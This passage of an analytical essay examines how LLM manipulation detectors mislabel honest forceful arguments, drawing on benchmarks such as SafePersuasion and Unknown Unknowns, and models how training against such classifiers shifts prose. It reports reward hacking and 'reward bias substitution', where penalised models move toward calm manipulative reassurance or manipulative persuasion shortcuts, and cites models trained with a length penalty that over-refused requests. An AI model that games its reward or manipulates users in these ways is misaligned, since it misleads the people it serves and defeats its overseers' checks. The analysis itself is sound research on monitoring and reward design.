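Rewriting experiments show that tone can change how a detector classifies an argument, but they don't measure how often detectors flag honest arguments in people's own wording. Measuring that requires real arguments that people have already labeled as rational persuasion or manipulation.

### Reddit comments sorted by hand

Kong, Rahman and colleagues (2025) built such a collection from ChangeMyView in *SafePersuasion*. They kept comments of 70 to 200 characters (about one to three sentences) with at least five upvotes. They removed comments that contained profanity or that an automatic filter rated as toxic, which left 18,160. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, then picked out 5,315 as probable rational persuasion and 1,381 as probable manipulation. The researchers randomly drew 900 comments from the first group and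 1,100 from the second.

Two of the researchers labelled the 2,000 comments without relying on the models' guesses. They both labelled the first 300, in six rounds of 50, and discussed their disagreements for one to three hours after each round. In the last two rounds they agreed on 85% to 89% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.69 to 0.71. They then split the other 1,700, so only one person judged each of those. They dropped comments that were unclear or not persuasive, which left 1,887, with 1,165 labelled as rational persuasion and 722 as manipulation.

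Each comment's label depended on its most prominent technique. Logical appeals, evidence, personal experience and questions that prompt reflection counted as rational. Appeals to negative emotion, authority, scarcity, conformity or the status quo counted as manipulation, as did "othering", which sets a good in-group against a bad out-group. A comment labelled rational therefore offers some kind of reason, but possibly a poor one. The false-positive rates below are for reasoned arguments in general, and the rate for sound ones could differ.

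### From precision and recall to false positives

Kong and colleagues gave three language models a definition of each of two classes and asked them to choose between the classes. They published precision and recall, which are enough to calculate the false-positive rate. Given only the definitions, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 0.795 and a precision of 0.615.

- It flagged 0.795 × 722 = 574 of the manipulative comments.
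- These were 61.5% of all its flags, so it flagged 574 / 0.615 = 933 comments in total.
- The other 933 − 574 = 359 flags fell on rational comments, which is 31% of the 1,165.

The same steps for Claude 3.5 Haiku give about 566 rational comments, or 49%. The researchers also tried adding two worked examples of each class to the prompt and telling the model to think step by step.

| Model | Prompt | Manipulative comments flagged | Rational comments flagged |
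|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Definitions only | 80% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | With examples | 72% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | Step by step | 84% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Definitions only | 90% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | With examples | 59% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step by step | 87% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Definitions only | 89% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | With examples | 77% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Step by step | 90% | 65% |

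The figures for Claude and Llama are approximate because both models refused to answer for a few comments, and the published scores exclude those comments.

Adding examples to the prompt lowered the false-positive rate of all three models, but mainly because GPT-4.1 and Claude flagged fewer comments of both kinds, manipulative and rational. Under every prompt, GPT-4.1 was about 49 percentage points more likely to flag a manipulative comment than a rational one, and Claude was 41 to 43 points more likely. Only Llama, the smallest model, became better at distinguishing the two kinds.

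GPT-4.1's 31% is close to the 35% of non-manipulative film dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo flagged in MentalManip, and both collections have the same weakness, which is that they include texts chosen because they looked manipulative. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini picked 1,100 of the comments as probable manipulation. At most 722 of these were then labelled manipulative and at most 113 were dropped, so at least 265 of the 1,165 rational comments were ones the older models had misclassified. If there were exactly 265 and GPT-4.1 flagged all of them, its rate on the other 900 would be about 10%. The rate for everyday comments is probably well below 31%, though the published figures don't show how far.

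The profanity and toxicity filters may have the opposite effect, because they removed many of the angriest comments, some of which presumably made good points.

### What the 31% leaves open about tone

Kong and colleagues did not report errors by style, so we cannot tell from their results whether forceful wording caused the false positives. If a quarter of the rational comments were forceful, GPT-4.1 could have flagged 70% of those and 18% of the rest, or 31% of both groups, and the published scores would be the same.

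A detector can also score well on these labels by recognising emotion. Of the 722 manipulative comments, 418 are "negative emotional appeals", which the researchers define as stimulating emotions such as guilt, fear, regret or shame. As in the propaganda datasets, an appeal can meet this definition even if the emotion suits the facts. A detector that flagged all of these appeals and nothing else would label 84% of all the comments correctly, compared with 75% for GPT-4.1's best result.

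Some sound arguments may therefore be among the comments labelled manipulative, where flagging them is scored as correct. The published example of othering is a comment saying that released prisoners "have no job, no home" and are more likely to harm themselves or society. Without the rest of the conversation, this could just as well be an argument for helping them. If such cases are common, the derived rates understate how often models flag sound arguments. The labelling scheme also leaves out misinformation, so a calm falsehood could count as rational persuasion, and if a model flagged it, the flag would be scored as a false positive.

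Disagreement over labels is unlikely to explain most of the errors. The two annotators differed on 11% to 15% of comments after their discussions, whereas GPT-4.1 differed from the final labels on 25% to 28%. But the annotators had a list of techniques and hours of practice, while the model was given only one general definition of manipulation.

### Newer models

More recently, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, used two small language models to answer 4,000 questions and set them up to manipulate the reader in about half of the answers. The manipulation took ten forms, including emotional pressure, invented credentials and hidden advertising. LLM judges then read each question and answer. The judges received a description of the kind of manipulation to look for in one condition, and a question about manipulation in general in the other.

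| Judge | General prompt: innocent answers flagged | General prompt: manipulative answers missed | Specific prompt: innocent answers flagged | Specific prompt: manipulative answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 27% | 11% | 18% |
| o3 | 3% | 52% | 10% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 7% | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 2% | 15% | 7% |

With the general prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged about half as many innocent answers as GPT-4.1, but it also missed more manipulation. The gap between the share of manipulative answers flagged and the share of innocent answers flagged rose only from 61 to 63 percentage points, so most of the apparent improvement came from flagging fewer answers overall. Models released since GPT-5.4 may do better.

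The prompt mattered as much as the model. In the emotional manipulation part of the test, Claude Opus 4 flagged 91% of the non-manipulative answers when asked about manipulation in general and 11% when given a definition of emotional manipulation. Longer instructions did not always help, because each extra definition gives a judge another reason to flag a text. When GPT-5.4 was given all ten definitions at once, its average false-positive rate rose from 10% to 21%, while the share of manipulation it missed fell from 27% to 18%.

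These rates don't apply directly to forceful arguments, because the innocent texts were ordinary answers to everyday questions. Honest texts that sound like manipulation should be harder to classify. But some of the flags may have been right. Srivastav and colleagues point out that an answer could contain a kind of manipulation other than the one they had induced, and their scoring would count a flag on that answer as a false positive. They still conclude that the judges also flagged plainly harmless answers.

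Two other recent tests used harder material but published no false-positive rates. In the customer-service study by Jiang and colleagues, the innocent texts were ordinary sales pushes, which resemble honest persuasion more closely than a neutral answer does. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash were each right about 62% of the time. The two classes were the same size, so each model flagged exploitative pushes only about 23 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. With that gap, a model that caught 80% of the exploitative pushes would wrongly flag 57% of the ordinary ones, and a model that caught half would wrongly flag 27%.

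Markiewicz, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Explanation*, asked models to name the emotional techniques in 238 Polish dialogues, including appeals to fear, guilt and shame. The most precise model, o3, averaged 63% precision, so more than a third of the techniques it named were not ones psychologists had found in the dialogues. However, every dialogue contained at least one technique, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would find one in a text that has none.

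### The validation of Google DeepMind's judge

The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used on Gemini's replies correctly classified 94.8% of clear examples but only 57.3% of borderline ones. For each cue, two to five university researchers who study manipulation or influence labelled the clear examples. The judge's accuracy, precision (0.928) and recall (0.938) on that set imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the examples that lacked the cue.

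Akbulut and colleagues' borderline set contained up to 100 previously flagged replies per cue and no obvious negatives. Two non-experts labelled each reply using written definitions and examples. The judge's precision against their labels was 0.699, so about three in ten of its flags appeared to be wrong. The researchers did not publish the judge's recall on this set, so readers cannot calculate its false-positive rate.

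An accuracy of 57.3% shows only how often the judge and the human labels agreed. It leaves open which of them was wrong in the rest. If their mistakes are unrelated, each of these situations produces agreement of about 57%:

- The human labels are always right, and the judge is right 57% of the time.
- The judge is right 95% of the time, and the human labels are right 58% of the time.
- Each is right 69% of the time.

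To help choose between the laypeople's and the judge's labels, Akbulut and colleagues asked experts to label a small sample of the same replies. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which has the same scale as kappa), was −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople, and 0.15 between the experts and the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge has captured a more stable, if conservative, version of the cues than laypeople have.

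The result is a good reason to distrust the lay labels, and therefore the 57.3% figure. It is only weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because 0.15 is also close to chance and the sample was small. Many of these replies may have no correct label. If manipulation is a matter of degree, as Cohen argues, people who agree on everything else about a borderline reply may still disagree about whether to call it manipulative.

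The judge found a cue in just 8.8% of Gemini's replies when the model had only a covert goal, so it cannot have wrongly flagged more than 8.8% of them. If its precision was the same as on the borderline set, between 2% and 3% of these replies were false alarms. That is far lower than GPT-4.1's rate on the Reddit comments. The judge's eight definitions with worked examples may explain the difference, but Gemini's replies may also be easier to classify than short comments from an argument.

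### Why most flags can be wrong

Every collection described here contains far more manipulation than most real text. Srivastav and colleagues use a standard formula to adjust for this. If π is the share of texts that are manipulative, then

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

Suppose 2% of texts on a platform are manipulative and GPT-4.1 performs as it did on the Reddit comments with definitions only. Out of 10,000 texts, 200 are manipulative, and the model flags 159 of them. It also flags 31% of the other 9,800, or about 3,020, so only 5% of its 3,179 flags are correct. On the Reddit comments, 38% of which were manipulative, 61.5% of the flags were correct.

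The result depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of texts are manipulative. If 10% were, 22% of the flags would be correct. The adjustment also assumes that the error rates stay the same, but GPT-4.1's false-positive rate is probably lower on comments that no model has pre-selected.

At a manipulation prevalence of 2%, 13% of flags would be correct with GPT-5.4's rates under the general prompt. About 25% would be correct with o3's rates, but o3 missed more than half of the manipulation. For half of the flags to be correct, a detector with GPT-4.1's recall would need a false-positive rate of 1.6%.

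Some detectors have rates that low in narrow fields. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a detector for product descriptions and web pages written to influence the AI models that rank them. It wrongly flagged 1.4% of Amazon texts and 0.4% of web texts. It also flagged only 1.7% of texts that had been legitimately restyled, for example in simpler or more technical language, so a detector need not be sensitive to every change of style. But it caught only 2.1% of texts rewritten to sound authoritative, which its developers counted as manipulation, compared with 70% of those padded with quotations. A detector can more easily achieve a low false-positive rate if it misses most kinds of manipulation.

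Fine-tuned classifiers can also do better than prompted judges when manipulation is fairly rare. Jiang and colleagues tested their classifiers on a set of replies, 9.1% of which were exploitative. Precision averaged over all thresholds was between 67% and 69%, compared with 9.1% for random flagging. However, many of the non-exploitative replies promoted nothing, which made them easy to classify correctly.

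Wrong flags waste moderators' time and may damage readers' trust in honest writers. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw labels naming and explaining its manipulative tactics shifted their beliefs 78% less towards that aim, and rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable. A mistaken label could harm an honest adviser in the same way, but the experiment could not test this because everyone in it talked to the manipulative chatbot. Smith and colleagues caution that poorly calibrated warnings may make people too sceptical of information from AI in general.

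### Which writers are most exposed

No published test appears to compare false-positive rates for different kinds of writer. The wording of the definitions that judges and annotators use suggests which writers are most at risk of being wrongly flagged, but this is only an inference.

Sound arguments are probably most likely to be flagged when they are warnings. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation by chatbots, describes false urgency as pressure through expressions such as "must act immediately", which leave the user no time to reflect or check. An honest evacuation order uses the same expressions for a good reason. Srivastav and colleagues illustrate emotional manipulation with "if we don't act now, consequences will be catastrophic", but a flood engineer might have to write the same about a failing dam. In both cases, a judge can recognise the phrase much more easily than the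 condition that makes it manipulative.

Campaigners' sound arguments could also be flagged when they evoke guilt or assign blame. Someone raising money for famine relief may need to say that people will die if readers do nothing, which Kong and colleagues' scheme could count as a negative emotional appeal. Their definition of othering could also cover a civil rights campaigner's accurate account of how one group mistreats another, because it attributes bad conduct to an out-group.

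That scheme counts personal experience as rational persuasion, so people who testify about their own lives should be less likely to be flagged. But the annotators chose the technique that stood out most, and in a survivor's account of abuse, the emotion may stand out more than the personal experience. Only 65 comments in the collection were labelled as personal experience, too few to show how models treat testimony.

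Writers who describe manipulation or extremism may be flagged for their vocabulary. Srivastav and colleagues trained simple classifiers on numerical representations of text, and these often flagged harmless answers that resembled manipulative ones. They give the example of a user who asks what right-wing extremists believe about immigration. A neutral summary of those beliefs necessarily repeats much of the extremists' language.

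Hedged writing seems unlikely to be flagged. One of Srivastav and colleagues' ten categories is strategic vagueness, in which a model hedges heavily to avoid committing to any claim. Under the general prompt, GPT-5.4 caught 90% of the emotional manipulation but less than 1% of the strategic vagueness. It may not classify vagueness as manipulation by default, since it caught 47% when told to look for it. Either way, a writer who wanted to avoid being flagged by this judge would do better to hedge, even when the evidence was strong.

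## What does training against such a classifier do to a model's prose?

Training a language model with a manipulation penalty makes answers with low classifier scores more probable. If those scores depend partly on tone, the model's tone should change too. The size of the change depends on the strength of the penalty and on what the rest of the reward favours.

### From scores to probabilities

Developers rarely train a model to maximise reward alone, because it may then drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective subtracts a charge for drifting:

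average reward − β × (distance from the original model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. At the best trade-off, nothing more can be gained by shifting a little probability from one answer to another. This means that an answer's reward, minus β times the logarithm of how much its probability has grown, must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives a standard result, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use to analyse penalties:

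π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

- x is the prompt, and y is one possible answer.
- π₀(y | x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and π(y | x) is the trained model's.
- R(x, y) is the total reward, r(x, y) − λ · m(x, y), where r is the reward model's score, m is the manipulation classifier's score and λ is the penalty weight.
- β is the price of drifting. A small β lets the reward change the model a lot.
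- exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z.
- Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1.

Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers, a and b, to the same prompt:

π(a | x) / π(b | x) = [π₀(a | x) / π₀(b | x)] × exp((R(x, a) − R(x, b)) / β).

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant about a carbon monoxide alarm showing a dangerous reading, and the assistant can reply with either the forceful or the flat boiler warning. The reward model scores the two equally, and before training the assistant gives them equally often. In the earlier calculation of how a classifier combines tone and content, the forceful warning scored 0.63 and the flat one 0.10. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, training makes the flat warning about 200 times as likely as the forceful one (exp((0.63 − 0.10) / 0.1) = exp(5.3) ≈ 200), although both give the same facts and advice.

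The assistant could also give two manipulative answers. In one, it calmly reassures the user that such alarms often go off for no reason, because its operator wants to avoid paying for a call-out. In the other, it forcefully pushes a new boiler. Their scores below come from the same earlier calculation.

| Answer | Classifier's score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
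| Flat warning (honest) | 0.10 | 25% | 93% |
| Calm reassurance (manipulative) | 0.37 | 25% | 6% |
| Forceful warning (honest) | 0.63 | 25% | 0.5% |
| Forceful sales pitch (manipulative) | 0.90 | 25% | 0.03% |

The penalty reduces manipulation from half of all answers to about 6%. But it lowers the probability of the forceful, truthful warning more than that of the calm, manipulative reassurance, so the reassurance, which could kill the tenant, ends up 13 times as likely as the warning.

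Training approaches this result in small steps. In the method Baldo and colleagues used, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If eight of the answers are forceful warnings and eight are flat ones, the average penalty is 0.365, so each flat warning's reward is 0.265 above the average and each forceful one's is 0.265 below it. If all 16 were forceful and had the same score, the penalty would lower every reward equally and have no effect. A penalty can therefore flatten a model's prose only where the model's answers already differ in tone.

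The 200-to-1 figure also depends on the chosen settings. If λ were 0.1, the flat warning would be only 1.7 times as likely as the forceful one.

### Reward models that favour confidence

The calculation assumed that the reward model scores both warnings equally, but reward models often score hedged answers lower. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a standard ranking, on questions with known answers. It compared answers that began "The answer is" with ones that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

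A good reward model should rank a correct direct answer highest, then a correct hedged one, a wrong hedged one and a wrong direct one. All five models instead tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was direct. Adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. The questions covered mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, so the size of the effect could differ for warnings or advice.

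A reward model can penalise hedges without favouring forceful language, however. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used an older reward model to score openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, openings with certainty markers 0.82 and openings with hedges −1.86. The human preferences used to train such models showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, and certainty markers were also slightly more common in rejected answers.

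Suppose the reward model gives the forceful boiler warning 0.3 more than the flat one because it sounds more confident. The flat warning's advantage falls from 0.53 to 0.23, and the odds in its favour fall from 200 to 1 to exp(2.3), or about 10 to 1. In general, training makes the flat version relatively more likely if

λ × (difference in classifier scores) > (difference in reward model scores).

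Here the two sides are equal when λ is about 0.57. Training favours the flat warning above that weight and the forceful one below it. The drift penalty β changes only the strength of that preference. The result also depends on how often the original model wrote each version. If it wrote the forceful warning 20 times as often as the flat one, training that shifted the odds tenfold toward the flat one would still leave the forceful one twice as common.

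The reward model's scale matters just as much. In Zhou and colleagues' test, openings with certainty markers scored 2.68 points higher than hedged ones. If full answers differed by as much, λ would have to exceed 5 for the flat warning to score higher. Training with λ = 1 might therefore flatten prose a great deal with one reward model and not at all with another.

A third kind of wording can score well with both the reward model and the classifier, so their effects don't have to cancel out. The assistant could write, "Your alarm shows a dangerous reading. The gas can kill people in their sleep. Leave the house and call the gas emergency line." This has no hedges, emotion words, certainty markers or explicit urgency. If it gets the full 0.3 bonus and a classifier score of 0.10, it becomes 20 times as likely as the hedged warning and 200 times as likely as the forceful one. The most likely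 result of training with both a typical reward model and a tone-sensitive penalty may therefore be plain, unhedged prose.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary preference training already moves models away from hedges. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after training on human preferences. The earlier versions used more hedges than certainty markers, but this was reversed in the later ones. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from short passages. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Ulmer and colleagues also found that commercial models' use of hedges varied greatly with the subject and the conversation, so no single rate describes a model.

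Different training data can make a reward model favour hedges instead. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs in which the preferred answer was usually longer and contained more hedges. The correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. With a reward model like this, the reward and the penalty would both push towards hedged prose.

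### When a penalty changes something else

A penalty can also change parts of an answer that it does not target. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this with length. Reward models have often favoured long answers, and a common remedy is to subtract a charge for each token, which is a word or part of a word:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They did four runs of 600 steps at each setting. They then asked the models 1,000 trivia questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The table below shows calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

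| Measure | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But on trivia questions without answer options, the stronger penalty made the models less accurate and more confident, and their stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of this damage, so the penalty must be responsible. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the damage.

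Most of the overconfidence came from a drop in accuracy of 15 percentage points, while confidence rose by only four. The size of that drop is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The models did not become significantly more or less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it.

Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", meaning that weakening one bias in a reward redirects training towards other features the reward still favours. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedges because hedges add words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. They did not test whether the reward for confidence caused the change, and they used only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts. Training can also shift towards caution instead of confidence. They cite an earlier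 experiment in which models trained with a similar length penalty refused requests out of excessive caution.

The experiment also shows that real training can stop well short of the optimum. With β = 0.02, as here, the formula implies that cutting ten tokens from an answer at λ = 8 would multiply its odds by exp(40) if the reward model's score stayed the same. In the experiment, the penalty shortened answers by only about a sixth. The 200-to-1 odds for the boiler warnings therefore show the direction of the pressure but are not a forecast of what a training run would produce.

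A manipulation classifier that responds to tone partly penalises tone, so substitution could happen there too. Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 to the score of every answer about the alarm except the flat warning, because it rewards both confident wording and good news. The shares below again assume that all four answers were equally common at first.

| Answer | Reward model's bonus | Classifier's score | Share without penalty | Share with penalty |
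|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat warning (honest) | 0 | 0.10 | 2% | 41% |
| Calm reassurance (manipulative) | 0.3 | 0.37 | 33% | 55% |
| Forceful warning (honest) | 0.3 | 0.63 | 33% | 4% |
| Forceful sales pitch (manipulative) | 0.3 | 0.90 | 33% | 0.3% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags both forceful answers. The penalty cuts the share of flagged answers from 66% to 4%, but the share of manipulative answers falls only from 66% to 55%, because calm reassurance replaces the sales pitch. The bonuses are invented, but the booking assistant that stopped lying and learned to discourage bookings may be a real example of such a change.

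Testing the classifier more thoroughly before training would not rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The same correction can have different effects on different starting models, and a fixed set contains no information about which answers a model will move towards. Developers have to examine what the trained model writes, including features the penalty did not target. For a penalty on tone, those would include hedging, flattery and omitted facts. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

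In a retest on five reward models, a published correction for length bias reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers together. Among answers to the same prompt, which are what training compares, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. A manipulation classifier could similarly appear unaffected by tone across a whole test set and still rate the flatter of two answers to the same question as less manipulative.

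Baldo and colleagues found that correcting one set of a reward model's biases left others for the trained model to exploit. They identified 20 habits that their counselling model developed during training, such as asking several questions at once. They then added about 15,000 comparisons to the reward model's training data, in which the preferred answer lacked these habits. A new counselling model trained with the corrected reward model still got worse as its reward rose, and it developed mostly different habits.

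Correcting a bias can also reverse it. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models, trained on data chosen to remove a preference for long answers, penalised long answers instead. These models were less likely to choose a correct solution to a mathematics problem over a wrong one when the correct solution was wordy. If a tone penalty overcorrected in the same way, an urgent but correct warning could score lower than a calm but wrong answer.

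### What happens to the prose of trained models

No published experiment appears to have trained a model against a manipulation classifier and measured the change in the model's emotion words, certainty markers, urgency or imagery. The drift towards flat prose is therefore a prediction based on the formula and evidence that classifiers respond to tone.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers trained models to change another model's beliefs, rewarding them for how far those beliefs moved. The models learned manipulative shortcuts. The researchers then added a penalty, with a weight of 0.3, whenever a separate auditing model detected a distortive or coercive strategy. Both strategies became less common. Coercion fell more, possibly because it is usually visible in the wording, whereas recognising a distortion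 often requires knowing the facts. Because the results are counts of strategies, they cannot show whether the remaining honest arguments became flatter.

An experiment at Google DeepMind provides better evidence that a judge's preferences can pass into a model's style. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small version of Gemma 4 to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and then judged them in pairs, and training made the winning arguments more probable. The researchers tracked 101 features of the writing, such as sentence length and the use of "because".

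The researchers compared the arguments from the model's second pass through the dilemmas with those from its first. Some features changed consistently in all three versions of the experiment. Half of these features correlated significantly with the reward, and 82% of those moved in the direction associated with higher reward. Words such as "must" and "should" were the feature most strongly associated with higher reward, and their frequency rose by about one standard deviation. Much of that increase came from longer answers, but a quarter of a standard deviation remained after the researchers allowed for length. When the trained model gave people everyday advice, the share of indirect, hedged replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

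The judge had seemed reliable beforehand, agreeing with human ratings on 78.5% of the pairs of human-written arguments where it gave a consistent verdict. But the model's moral judgement did not improve along with its style, and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

If a reward for "must" makes a model use it more, a penalty should make the model use it less. This is an inference from one small model, trained only once in each version of the experiment. The judge was a copy of that model, so an independent classifier might have a weaker influence. Not every feature followed the reward, since bullet points became more common although the reward slightly disfavoured them.

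Training on a judge's preferences can also make a model hedge more, even if nobody instructs it to. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on pairs of answers that an LLM judge had rated. Across three test sets, the trained model used "seems to" and its variants 4.1 times as often as before, and "appears to" 2.1 times as often. The share of answers with at least one hedge also rose. If training also made the answers longer, that could account for part of both increases. The added hedging may have been appropriate, since the model often described things that were not in the picture.

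The main evidence against the prediction is that penalties from an LLM judge can make prose livelier. When Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling model with the reward model alone, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a separate experiment on creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Penalties for such habits raised the counselling model's average quality late in training from 3.39 to 3.84 on an independent benchmark. The largest gain, from 2.52 to 3.66, was in a category covering natural and unformulaic writing.

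Unlike a manipulation classifier, each of these penalties targeted one specific habit. A language model wrote the penalty after finding the habit in the current answers, and dropped it when the habit disappeared. A model that has to avoid an overused opening can still begin a reply in many other ways, but one trained against a classifier that responds to fear, urgency and certainty in general has far fewer ways to say that a house is full of poisonous gas. The experiment therefore suggests that narrow penalties need not flatten prose, but it provides little evidence about broad ones.

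Some flattening also happens without any penalty on manipulation. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed the OLMo language models through post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant. An emotion classifier detected much less surprise, curiosity and conflict in the later versions' fiction, and more neutral narration rather than other strong feelings. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found that stories also became more predictable. As measured by a model from another family, stories by post-trained OLMo 2 models were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token than those by the original model. For Zephyr, another model family, the drop was 24% to 25%.

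However, post-training does not always reduce emotion. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) measured how much frustration models expressed when continuing a conversation, and found that post-training lowered it in OLMo and Qwen but raised it in Gemma. From neutral starting points, the post-trained Gemma model expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for the original model. A model's complaints about its own difficulties differ from a warning meant to alarm a reader, and fiction differs from both. But these studies show that ordinary post-training can shift a model's emotional tone in either direction. If a model trained with a manipulation penalty writes flat prose, that is therefore only weak evidence that the penalty is responsible, unless the same model trained without it writes more forcefully.

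## Does flatter prose protect readers, and what does it cost them?

Flatter prose protects readers if forceful wording helps manipulation succeed, but it also harms them if it makes honest messages less effective. A developer who penalises forceful language as a stand-in for manipulation assumes that the protection outweighs the harm.

### The case for a crude penalty

A defender of penalising forceful language can accept that much of it is honest and still argue that missing manipulation does more harm than flattening honest prose. If a model manipulates a user into a bad investment, the user may lose their savings, whereas good advice in dull prose still reaches the user. A popular model also repeats its habits in millions of conversations. And tone is visible in the text, while the facts that would expose a lie often aren't, so a developer can penalise tone before anyone has built a better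 detector.

A short calculation shows what this argument needs. Let p be the probability that a forceful message is manipulative. Let M be the harm it does if it is, and H the harm of flattening it if it is honest. If flattening a manipulative message removed all of its harm, the penalty would pay whenever

p × M > (1 − p) × H.

In the earlier example, where one message in ten was manipulative, a forceful message whose content looked sound had a 16% chance of being manipulative. Flattening it would be worthwhile if M were more than 5.25 times H, which is easy to believe if H is only a loss of eloquence.

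However, flattening a message leaves its false claims and omissions in place. If it removes only a share s of the harm, the condition becomes

p × s × M > (1 − p) × H.

M must be more than 10.5 times H if s is 50%, and more than 52.5 times H if s is 10%. The case for the penalty therefore depends on how much of manipulation's effect comes from tone and how much honest messages lose without it.

### Emotional wording and bad arguments

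In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested whether emotional wording makes bad arguments harder to recognise. They took 200 short fallacious arguments from teaching materials, 40 for each of five fallacies, such as attacking the person or generalising from too few cases. Language models then produced 800 emotional versions by adding a personal story or an imagined scene, or by substituting loaded words. Three people read each argument and either named the fallacy or chose "none".

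People's F1 score for naming the fallacy was 0.563 on the original arguments and about 0.48 on the emotional ones, a relative fall of 14.5%. Imagined scenes lowered the score the least, to an average of 0.505, compared with 0.473 for loaded words and 0.468 for stories.

Emotional wording had a smaller effect on whether people noticed any fallacy at all. They noticed one in about 91% of the originals and 86% of the emotional versions. This result matters more for protection, because a reader who sees that an argument is bad is fairly safe even if they misname the flaw. The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing.

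Even the smaller effect is hard to interpret because every argument in the experiment was fallacious. Emotional wording may have weakened people's judgement, or it may have made them more lenient towards all arguments, including sound ones they would otherwise have rejected. Some rewrites also changed the argument. In a preliminary check, the models preserved the original reasoning in 89% of cases. The researchers then dropped the strategy that most often disrupted it and kept the better models, so the final share was probably higher. But in one published example, people who "don't like" K-pop became people who "hate" it, which changes the claim as well as making it more emotional.

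Readers also reported the emotion they felt most strongly. Their F1 was 0.283 when they felt fear, 0.337 when they felt sadness, 0.437 when they felt nothing and 0.528 when they felt enjoyment. This fits the idea that fear weakens scrutiny, but it is only a correlation, and a reader may feel afraid because an argument has already convinced them. The result also does not support penalising pleasant emotions. Chen and colleagues reject the common practice of treating emotion as a fallacy, noting that fear is justified if the house is burning.

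### Confident wording and missed errors

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied certainty markers and hedges. They showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about it and the model's moral verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. The rest left out a necessary step, contradicted itself or described something not in the picture. They varied the tone by changing individual words, such as "may" in the hedged version and "definitely" in the confident one, and asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

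| Wording | Explanations that people flagged as containing an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Average trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
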